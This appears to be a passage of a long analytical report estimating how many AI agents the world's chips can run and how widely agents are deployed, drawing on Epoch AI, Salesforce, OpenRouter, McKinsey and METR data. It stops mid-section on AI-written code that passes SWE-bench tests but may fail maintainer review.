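To measure growth, Epoch AI compares chips on the work that agents do, using its Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on the size and speed of the chip's memory and on its connections to other chips. The usual measure, peak performance, is the number of simple operations a chip can perform per second at a given precision, such as 8 bits per number, and does not account for memory.

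Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news article on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity. At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months.

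Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 can do the agent work of eight H200s, the best chips of the previous generation, though its advantage in peak performance is much smaller.

Epoch AI calculated these capacities with a model. When it checked the model against real results for Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. An error like that greatly affects the estimated number of agents but affects the growth estimate less, since a model that overstates every chip's output by the same factor still gets the growth rate right. If software achieves a smaller share of the potential output on new chips than on old ones, however, the growth estimate of 4.6 is too high.

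Epoch AI expects growth to slow for two reasons, which the Russian article sets out. First, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. That is less than the 4.6-fold annual growth in total capacity, and the total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. For example, if capacity grows from 1 to 4.6 in a year, the addition is 3.6. If additions then grow 3.3-fold each year, capacity reaches about 16.5 the next year, which is growth by a factor of 3.6, and the factor falls to 3.4 the year after. Second, the step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's next platform, the Vera Rubin VR200, has only about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300.

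Longer records also point to annual growth of between 3- and 4.5-fold. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Agents with long contexts depend more on bandwidth, so the higher range may be the better guide for them as long as memory remains the bottleneck.

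### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The number of agents that the world's chips can run also depends on how much hardware a given task needs, and that amount is shrinking. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The study tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each benchmark over three years. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year.

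Roodman and Bye's most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in the sciences at doctoral level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times less. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The example fits their finding that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The initial rate is 75-fold a year, and two years later it is 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

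*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by MIT researchers using data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. It attributes the fall to market forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

The price of answering an exam question may be a poor guide to the price of an agent's work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Both objections seem fair. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

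### Fixed ability and the frontier

If reaching a given level of ability takes less hardware every year, the number of possible agents at that level grows faster than the hardware does. The two published factors can't simply be multiplied to get 60-fold growth a year (4.6 × 13), because both include the effect of better chips. The GB300 raised the world's capacity for agents, which is part of the 4.6, and made each answer cheaper, which is part of the 13.

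One way to avoid this is to exclude cheaper hardware from the fall in AI's price. Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing has. This compares rates of decline, so it implies that computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year (the sixth root of 13). That leaves a factor of about 8.5 for everything else, and multiplying it by the 4.6-fold growth in chip capacity gives 39. The other way is to keep the full fall in price and multiply it by growth in spending instead of chip capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which gives a factor of 39 to 52.

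The two results agree partly by luck. Chip performance per dollar probably improved by more than 1.5 times in the year Blackwell arrived, so the first calculation should adjust for a larger improvement. Companies also spend much of their computing budget on research, and a price cut that comes out of profits doesn't free any chips. These data can support little more than the claim that the factor is in the tens.

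If each new frontier model needs more chip time than the last, the number of frontier agents the world can run grows more slowly than the hardware. *The Price of Progress* argues that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only because people used more expensive models. In the following invented example, hardware capacity grows fourfold a year, better software cuts the capacity needed for a fixed level of ability by a factor of eight each year, and each new frontier model needs twice as much capacity as the last.

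| Possible number of agents | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As able as the best model of year 0 | 1 million | 32 million | 1,024 million |
| Using the best model of the day | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |

Both rows describe the same chips. Li and Bye's estimate shows a similar contrast at a single date, with 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on frontier models.

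Whether the possible number of agents is growing faster than capability depends on which agents are counted. METR's time horizons have been growing by a factor of seven to ten a year. The maximum number of frontier agents has been rising more slowly than that, and the maximum number of agents of fixed ability has probably been rising faster. But this compares hours with numbers of agents, which Lewis's argument rules out. In numbers of agents alone, frontier agents remain scarce while agents with last year's ability become abundant. Whether that abundance matters depends on how much useful work last year's models can do.

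### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the supply of tokens with several indirect signs of demand. It estimated that supply, for a fixed model and context length, was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processed had been growing about tenfold a year, and the publication Exponential View reported similar growth for all providers together.

Epoch AI estimated demand by extrapolating from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey said they used AI daily. If all of those daily users matched Meta's figure, they would need about 200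 million tokens a second. If they matched Apple's, they would need about 4 billion.

The chips of late 2025 could supply 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, five times the upper estimate of demand. At the growth rates above, demand would close that gap in about a year and a half. For requests of 128,000 tokens, the chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second, which is within the estimated range of demand. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for agents.

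The evidence that demand is growing rapidly is better than the evidence for its current level. Apple's $300 figure is a spending limit, not a record of what engineers spend, and few companies use AI as heavily as Meta. However, the tenfold rise covers tokens from models of every size, and Epoch AI does not know how much of it came from small, cheap ones. If small models account for most of the rise, demand for a model the size of Kimi K2.6 has grown less than tenfold.

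Use can't exceed supply for long, so in a shortage prices for the largest models rise or providers ration them. Anthropic, for example, has cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at quieter times. Many users can also switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly enough that Epoch AI does not expect everyday users to lose access to capabilities they already have.

Five months later, Li and Bye raised the opposite possibility, a surplus of computing power. If the revenues of leading AI developers keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If only a fifth of the computing power in Li and Bye's estimate served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Either demand will grow faster, prices will fall, or many of those agents will be idle. The two analyses are compatible, because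 a shortage in 2026 encourages building, and an industry that keeps building for years in response can end up with too much. However, the assumption of constant prices is hard to accept, given how fast Epoch AI itself finds them falling.

### Why the ceiling is not a count

The range of 33 to 171 million is the number of agents the hardware could run if the whole supply ran frontier agents around the clock. None of these figures is a count of agents in use, and the actual number is lower for several reasons.

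Epoch AI's data track chips shipped, not all of which will be running. It notes that deployment comes later and that some chips may never go into service. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could hold the hardware back. Most of the chips that do run serve other purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and such companies must split their share between serving customers and research. In the 2025 estimate, only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference. Applying Li and Bye's assumed share of a fifth reduces the estimate of 33 to 171 million agents to about 7 to 34 million, and even that requires every paying customer to be running an agent instead of chatting. Running that many agents would also require people to have work for them and trust them with it.

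The number of agents the world's chips can run may also grow at a different rate from the number in use. As long as agents use only a small share of the chips, their number can grow much faster than the supply of chips, because companies can reassign chips from other uses. Once agents use most of the capacity, their number can grow only as fast as companies add chips or reduce the computing power each agent needs.

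## Agents in use: company counts, surveys and traffic

The world's supply of chips limits how many agents can run at once, but nobody has counted how many agents people run, so the evidence is indirect. Software companies count the agents their customers set up, pollsters ask managers and workers whether they use AI, and one platform that passes requests to AI models sorts its traffic into human and agent use. The yearly growth rates range from zero to more than a hundredfold. Many of the figures come from companies that sell agents, or advice about agents, and benefit if the numbers look large.

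### Agents per company

The Agentic Enterprise Index, from the business software company Salesforce, uses records from Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents that do jobs such as answering customers' questions. According to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce*, the average company in the index had five agents in production in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026. The average grew 2.6-fold in 14 months, or about 2.3-fold a year.

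Records of use are better evidence than a survey because they don't depend on what a manager remembers. Counting only agents in production also leaves out trials that never went live. But the index covers an unusual group of companies, because a business qualified only if it had agents in production every month from February 2025 to April 2026 (Salesforce, 2026). Ellison, on the news site Forkast, calls this a "survivorship filter".

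The filter removes companies that gave up on agents and companies that started later. In an invented example of its effect, 100 companies have five agents each in February 2025. By April 2026, 60 of them have 13 agents each and the other 40 have given up on agents. Another 300 companies have started later and have four agents each.

| Companies | Agents, February 2025 | Agents, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
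| 60 that kept going | 300 | 780 |
| 40 that gave up | 200 | 0 |
| 300 that started later | 0 | 1,200 |
| All | 500 | 1,980 |

An index that used Salesforce's rule would include only the first row and show 2.6-fold growth. The average number of agents per company with agents rose only from 5 to 5.5, while the total number of agents quadrupled. The rule therefore tends to exaggerate growth at the typical company, but it can understate total growth because it ignores new customers.

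Many companies seem to abandon agents or at least cut back on them. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* cites a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders, in which 49% had scaled back the introduction of agents when running costs exceeded the value delivered. Salesforce's index would still include a company that cut back, but not one that switched off all its agents for a month.

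The average of 13 agents is also a poor measure of how much work they do, because the index counts each agent a company has set up as one, however many conversations it handles at once. Gemma, an agent at the jewellery company Pandora, handles 60% of routine support requests at peak times, according to Salesforce. The index counts Gemma as one agent, while Epoch AI, which counts running sessions, might count it as hundreds.

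Salesforce's measures of activity have grown much faster than its count of agents. The average number of actions per customer account grew by 31% a month, or about 25-fold a year. Dividing that by the growth in agents per company gives an 11-fold yearly rise in actions per agent. Salesforce also counts "agentic work units", each a task reasoned through, a decision made or an action taken. Agentforce produced 734 million of them in April 2026, a number growing by 15% a month, or a little over fivefold a year.

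Oddly, actions per account grew much faster than total work units. The units may include a lot besides actions. The index may also overrepresent customers whose use grew fastest, since its selection rule would tend to favor them. Salesforce invented the work unit and decides what counts as one, so its total of 734 million can't be compared with any other company's.

### Twenty agents or 150,000?

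Two forecasts of the number of agents per company have similar starting counts but differ by a factor of thousands in their projections. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary whose software connects companies' computer systems, surveyed 1,050 IT professionals in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia in October and November 2025. Computer Weekly's *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce* reports that their organisations had 12 agents on average and that the number was projected to rise by 67% over two years. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the average global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

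| | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft survey | 12 in late 2025 | 20 in late 2027 | ×1.3 |
| Salesforce's index, if the trend continues | 13 in April 2026 | 67 in April 2028 | ×2.3 |
| Gartner forecast | under 15 in 2025 | over 150,000 in 2028 | ×21 or more |

The companies differ in size, but the starting figures are so close that size can't explain much of the disagreement. The definition of an agent probably explains more. According to the news site Claw Times, MuleSoft's count includes ready-made agents that come with subscription software (36% of the total) and agents embedded in larger business platforms, as well as agents that companies build themselves. With that definition, the average could be as low as 12 only if respondents counted each product once, however many employees used it.

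Gartner's announcement doesn't define an agent. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that Gartner links the growth to office software such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and that its analyst Max Goss mentioned agents that summarise documents for individual employees. Gartner also expects employees to build and share agents, some without permission. If each employee's assistant counts as a separate agent, a company with 100,000 staff reaches 150,000 agents at one and a half per person. On that definition the forecast isn't absurd, but much of the growth could happen overnight, when a software supplier switches on a feature for all its users.

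If the number of agents per company grew at a steady rate to Gartner's figure, it would reach about 300 in 2026 and 7,000 in 2027. Infocom reports that the forecast is based on several surveys and usage data, but without the definition, nobody outside Gartner can check whether companies are on track.

Both forecasts come from companies with related products to sell. MuleSoft's software connects isolated systems, and its survey found that half of all agents operate in isolation. Gartner published its forecast with six steps for controlling "agent sprawl" and pointed its clients to further research. A very large forecast makes that advice seem more urgent. MuleSoft had no obvious reason to prefer a small number, so its survey is probably a fair guide to what IT departments were planning in late 2025. Such plans can go out of date quickly. At 7% growth a month, the companies in Salesforce's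 index would add 67% in less than eight months.

In a separate forecast about sales departments, Gartner (2026) predicts that agents will outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople will say agents have made them more productive.

### The share of organisations and workers

Surveys can show how widely agents have spread, which counts per company can't. The consultancy McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year. In 2026, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The share grew by a factor of about 1.5, but that rate can't last, because three more years of it would take the share to 130%.

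In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as the year before. This is compatible with wider use of agents, because the profit question covers AI of every kind and isn't limited to large organisations, and a company can expand its use of agents for some time before the savings exceed the costs. But the flat share is evidence against the idea that wider use is already raising profits at many more companies. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from evidence that clients' competitors are moving ahead and from evidence that many companies need help.

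"Scaling" and "deploying" are both loose terms. In MuleSoft's survey, 89% of organisations in the UK and Ireland said they already deployed AI agents. In the foreword to the same report, Beena Ammanath of the consultancy Deloitte writes that 40% of organisations have deployed autonomous agents and another 41% plan to do so within a year. The two figures may describe different groups of companies, but the word "autonomous" could also account for much of the gap, since survey answers are sensitive to such wording.

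Government statistics give a lower figure. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms it is above 60%. The Census Bureau doesn't sell AI products, so its figures are a useful check on vendors' figures. However, they cover AI in general, so they give only an upper limit on the share of businesses using agents.

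Workers report more use than businesses do. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Both results can be correct, because a share of businesses counts a shop with four employees the same as a bank with 40,000. Employees also use AI without their employer's involvement, so an owner who answers a survey may not know about it. PPC Land cites research by the security company LayerX that found 47% of companies' AI conversations took place outside the companies' controls.

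None of these questions shows whether AI is doing work that a person would otherwise have done. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked about this more directly in a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published in August 2026. One in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

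This is close to what "deployment" ought to mean, because it concerns real work that used to go to someone else, but it doesn't count agents. A worker who asks a chatbot for a translation instead of hiring a translator would presumably say yes, as would someone who had delegated a single small job. The survey also gives a figure for only one date, so it can't show how fast delegation is growing.

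### OpenRouter's traffic data

The fastest growth appears in the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models through a single account. Requests to many companies' models pass through OpenRouter, so it can see how customers use them. According to Tom's Hardware, it infers whether a request comes from an agent by looking at seven signals, including how often the model calls tools, how many turns an exchange has and how much time passes between requests. OpenRouter combines the signals into a weighted score for each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, and labels the key as agentic, human or mixed.

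OpenRouter gives each key a single label, which makes the results less precise than they look. If a company uses one key for both a chatbot and a coding agent, all of that key's traffic goes in one category. If the company's use gradually becomes more agentic and OpenRouter changes the label, all of the key's tokens change category at once. Some of the measured growth in agent traffic could therefore come from relabeling existing traffic. The mixed category is also large enough to matter, and it grew 4.7-fold between February and August 2026.

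On 6 February 2026, agents overtook humans in token use on OpenRouter. From February to August, agent use grew 14-fold to 7.3 trillion tokens, and human use grew 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion. These figures are seven-day averages and appear to be daily amounts, because they are too small to be weekly ones. OpenRouter was already handling about 28 trillion tokens a week in June, according to SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*.

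Fourteenfold growth in about six and a half months is a doubling every seven weeks. At that rate, a year's growth would be more than a hundredfold, although few things grow that fast for long. A longer record gives a lower rate. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by OpenRouter's head of insights, Peter Walker, reports that OpenRouter processed half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion by late September 2026, or about 30-fold growth a year. The average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14 over the same period, so customers' weekly spending grew more slowly, from roughly $0.4 million to $23 million, or about 11-fold a year.

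### What a token count includes

Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the data, points out that tokens measure the amount of text processed. They don't measure the number of agents or users, or how many tasks succeed, so 7.3 trillion tokens for agents against 1.4 trillion for humans doesn't mean there are five agents for every person. A person may also have asked for the agent's work.

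Rereading cached text also inflates the agents' token total, and accounts for more than 85% of it. At each step of a task, the model rereads everything so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the twentieth, a total of 210,000 over the 20 steps. Only 20,000 of those are new, so 90% are rereading. An agent that takes 40 steps reads 820,000 tokens, of which 95% are rereading.

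Doubling the number of steps has almost quadrupled the number of tokens. As agents become able to work on longer tasks, token counts can therefore grow much faster than the number of agents, and faster than the steps they take. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published the OpenRouter data, says cached tokens account for nearly all of the relative growth in token use.

Agents no longer lead if reread text is excluded. At most 15% of their 7.3 trillion tokens are new, or about 1.1 trillion, compared with a human total of 1.4 trillion. The human total must include some cached text too, so the amounts of new text may be close. Weighting tokens by price gives a similar result. Mboizi (2026), in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, reports that OpenAI charges $4.00 per million input tokens for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but $0.40 if they are cached. At those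 prices, 7.3 trillion input tokens with 85% cached cost about as much as 1.7 trillion new ones.

The cached share is uncertain. Assodigitale's *OpenRouter* (2026), an Italian report on the same data, puts it at almost 70% rather than more than 85%. At 70%, agents would have processed about 2.2 trillion new tokens, still more than humans.

### How typical is OpenRouter?

SaaStr reports that OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the world's AI inference, and its customers aren't a random sample. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for about 60% of its tokens but only 26% of spending, according to Walker. Assodigitale notes that these models tend to use more tokens for the same job than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenRouter's data also leave out people who use ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app and programmers who use Codex or Claude Code directly. It is hard to know whether these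 omissions make the agents' share of tokens too high or too low.

The growth rate probably overstates growth in the market as a whole, because a platform also grows by winning customers from competitors. Google's token total is much larger and has been growing about tenfold a year. Andreessen Horowitz also has a financial interest, as an investor in OpenRouter.

According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, economists at the corporate card provider Ramp, tested how independently agents work by looking at when businesses use AI. They reasoned that agents working on their own would keep running through the weekend. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. They concluded that employees still start and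 supervise most AI use during working hours.

This result is evidence only against the claim that large numbers of agents already work around the clock. Agents' token use could still be growing very fast, because an employee who sets five agents to work on a weekday afternoon can use a huge number of tokens before going home.

The fall in Sunday's share is harder to interpret. If independent agents' use were spread evenly over the week, 14.3% of it would fall on Sunday. If all other use followed the same weekly pattern as card transactions, a Sunday share of 9.8% would mean that independent agents used about 42% of businesses' tokens in late 2025, and a share of 6.3% would mean that they used none by the following summer. Such a fall in nine months seems very unlikely. More likely, the early heavy users included many programmers and founders who worked at weekends, while later ones worked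 office hours. If so, Sunday's share depends on who is using AI as well as on how independent the agents are.

Ramp's data support rapid growth in token use. Businesses on its platform spent 1.65% more on tokens in October than in September, while the average price fell by 21%. If the entire price drop happened in that month, they bought about 29% more tokens. OpenRouter recorded a 37% rise in tokens in the same month.

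### How all the growth rates can be right

| What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey) | ×1.0 |
| Large organisations scaling agents (McKinsey) | ×1.5 |
| Agents per company in Salesforce's index | ×2.3 |
| Work units on Agentforce | ×5 |
| Spending on tokens at OpenRouter | ×11 |
| Actions per customer account on Agentforce | ×25 |
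| All tokens at OpenRouter | ×30 |
| Agents' tokens at OpenRouter, from six and a half months of data | more than ×100 |

These figures measure different parts of the same process. The total number of tokens that companies' agents use is a product:

tokens = companies with agents × agents per company × tokens per agent

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If the number of companies with agents grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and the number of agents at each by 2.3, the total number of agents grows by about 3.4. If tokens grow tenfold, as at Google, each agent must use about three times as many as a year earlier; if they grow 30-fold, as at OpenRouter, about nine times as many. The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines data from different groups of companies and much of the traffic isn't from agents. But neither result is surprising when agents take more steps, reread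 more text and handle more conversations. Salesforce's own data show an 11-fold yearly rise in actions per agent.

AI use is also uneven across companies, which averages don't show. PPC Land cites OpenAI data on output tokens, which exclude the text that models read, so rereading doesn't affect the count. The typical company's output has roughly doubled, while the top tenth of companies have increased theirs more than 17-fold since April 2025. Among technology and other information companies, the top tenth increased theirs 32.5-fold. A small group like this can account for most of the growth in tokens while hardly changing the share of companies that use agents, because each already counted as a user.

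The best measure of deployment to compare with capability depends on the question. Token use, which the heaviest users dominate, is useful for estimating how much computing power agents will need. To judge how soon agents will change ordinary workplaces, it is better to use the share of organisations with agents and the typical company's use, which have both grown far more slowly.

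## Coding agents: slow adoption or missing ability?

Most companies use agents far less than one would expect from the best benchmark results. Either firms are slow to adopt a technology that already works, or the technology still lacks an ability that real jobs require. If firms are slow, use could keep growing for years even if models stopped improving. If models lack an ability, use will stay limited until they gain it, and may then rise quickly. Software development is the best field for testing these explanations because researchers have measured both capability and use most closely there.

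### Amodei and Patel on diffusion

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, debated the question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described one exponential in model capability and a second, which follows from it, in the diffusion of models through the economy. He considers this diffusion faster than that of any earlier technology, but not instant.

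His example was Claude Code, which a developer can install and start using at once. Individual developers and start-ups adopt such tools many months before a large food company does. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Someone may also have to change access permissions or rewrite old software that hinders the agent.

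Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He pointed out that firms pay people more than $50 trillion in wages even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI model should be easier to take on, he argued, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share knowledge, and a firm that has vetted one copy has vetted them all. Since firms still hire people, he reasoned that models must lack something people have, which he thinks is the ability to learn on the job. When he asks models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't coach them to improve over months as he would an employee.

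Patel's comparison leaves out that firms already have contracts, managers and ways of checking references for human employees, and need to build the equivalents for agents. But they do much of that work only once, so his argument gets stronger with time. If a company approved an agent two years ago and still gives it only small jobs, legal review is probably not the reason.

Amodei accepted part of the argument. He said models' unreliable use of computers was holding back deployment, although their scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. But he said coding agents don't need to learn on the job, because they can read a company's whole codebase before they start. Patel replied that this makes coding unusual, since few other jobs have a written record of almost everything a newcomer has to learn. Both men therefore think models lack some abilities,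 but they disagree about how much of the delay this explains.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the diffusion explanation, because it implies that Anthropic's products already work and that sales will keep growing as customers catch up.

### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI had made a similar argument a month earlier in *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI tried to measure this gap.

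The main measure is reasoning tokens, which a model produces as it works through a problem before answering. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

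The sevenfold figure compares users with one another, so it doesn't measure the gap between use and capability. If every subscriber used ten times as much reasoning, the ratio would still be seven. Heavy users may also have harder questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the measure doesn't capture what the models could do at their best. It also says the overhang is widening, but a ratio from a single period can't show that. The Enterprise figures can even support Patel, because more than 80% of users had tried each feature. If many of them then went back to simple requests, they may have found that the advanced features didn't help much.

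OpenAI bases the capability side of the gap on GDPval, its own test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 completed about 70% of them to an expert's standard. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether a model that passes such a test can do the corresponding work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI praises the care that went into GDPval but considers benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

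OpenAI also has something to sell, and its report lists services for governments, from school programmes to cybersecurity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the part of OpenAI that offers them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that countries slow to use AI may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Simo, OpenAI's head of products, predicts in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leading AI company will be the one that turns research into useful products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar case earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*. Customers who believe the models are ready have a reason to buy more subscriptions and training now instead of waiting for a better model.

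### How quickly programmers took up AI

Programmers have been quick to try AI. Dubach puts the share of developers who use AI coding tools at 93% (*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*). Agents have also spread quickly. By February 2026, a year after Anthropic launched Claude Code, it was writing about 4% of all commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, according to METR (2026). Amodei said that models were already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic.

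The three percentages measure different things. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can count among the 93%, while the 4% covers only one company's agent. Amodei himself considers the share of lines of code a very weak measure of progress, because a model could write all the code and still leave much of a software engineer's job to people, including setting up computers, testing features and writing design documents.

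Dubach cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which the share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%. Two thirds complained of answers that were only almost right. Slow procurement can't explain that complaint, since the people making it were already using the tools.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR has run two trials to find out whether AI makes experienced developers faster. In both, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took.

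| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, AI made the developers slower. Patel cited this result in arguing against Amodei and noted that the developers had felt more productive. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Its results suggest that AI made developers faster, but both confidence intervals include zero.

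METR considers the second set of results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

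In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each without AI, and AI saves 5% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 47.5%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

The real bias may be smaller, because developers' expectations are not very accurate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated an average speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was only 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The withheld tasks could have shown larger gains, but developers' belief that they would is weak evidence.

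The trials also became harder to interpret as people began to run several agents at once. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't tell how much time to record. Others chose different tasks when they could use AI, or wrote more tests and documentation.

If the improvement between the trials is real, it supports both sides of the dispute. Models got better during 2025, as Patel's explanation requires, but developers also had months to learn how to use them, which is part of diffusion. The trials can't separate the two effects, but they show that slow adoption in early 2025 could have been sensible, since the tools made at least some experts slower. A year later, some developers were turning down paid work rather than give up AI. They may have valued the effort it saved them as much as the time.

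### Productivity inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff face few of the obstacles that Amodei described, because they build the tools and don't have to buy them. In February 2026 he guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by a modest 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic sells coding models, so he had a reason to guess high.

Later data suggest a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

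Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose questions and interpret results. A simple formula, which is not necessarily the one Kwa used, shows how the two can be related:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of code to the research. If s is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 2.8. If s is one quarter, it multiplies output by only 1.7. If half of the new code is unnecessary, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output doubles when s is one half.

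Analysts also disagree about whether AI is behind Anthropic's faster progress. Naam reports that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

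Automated tests can make agents look more useful than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a model's solution works. In practice, a project's maintainers also read proposed changes before adding them. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

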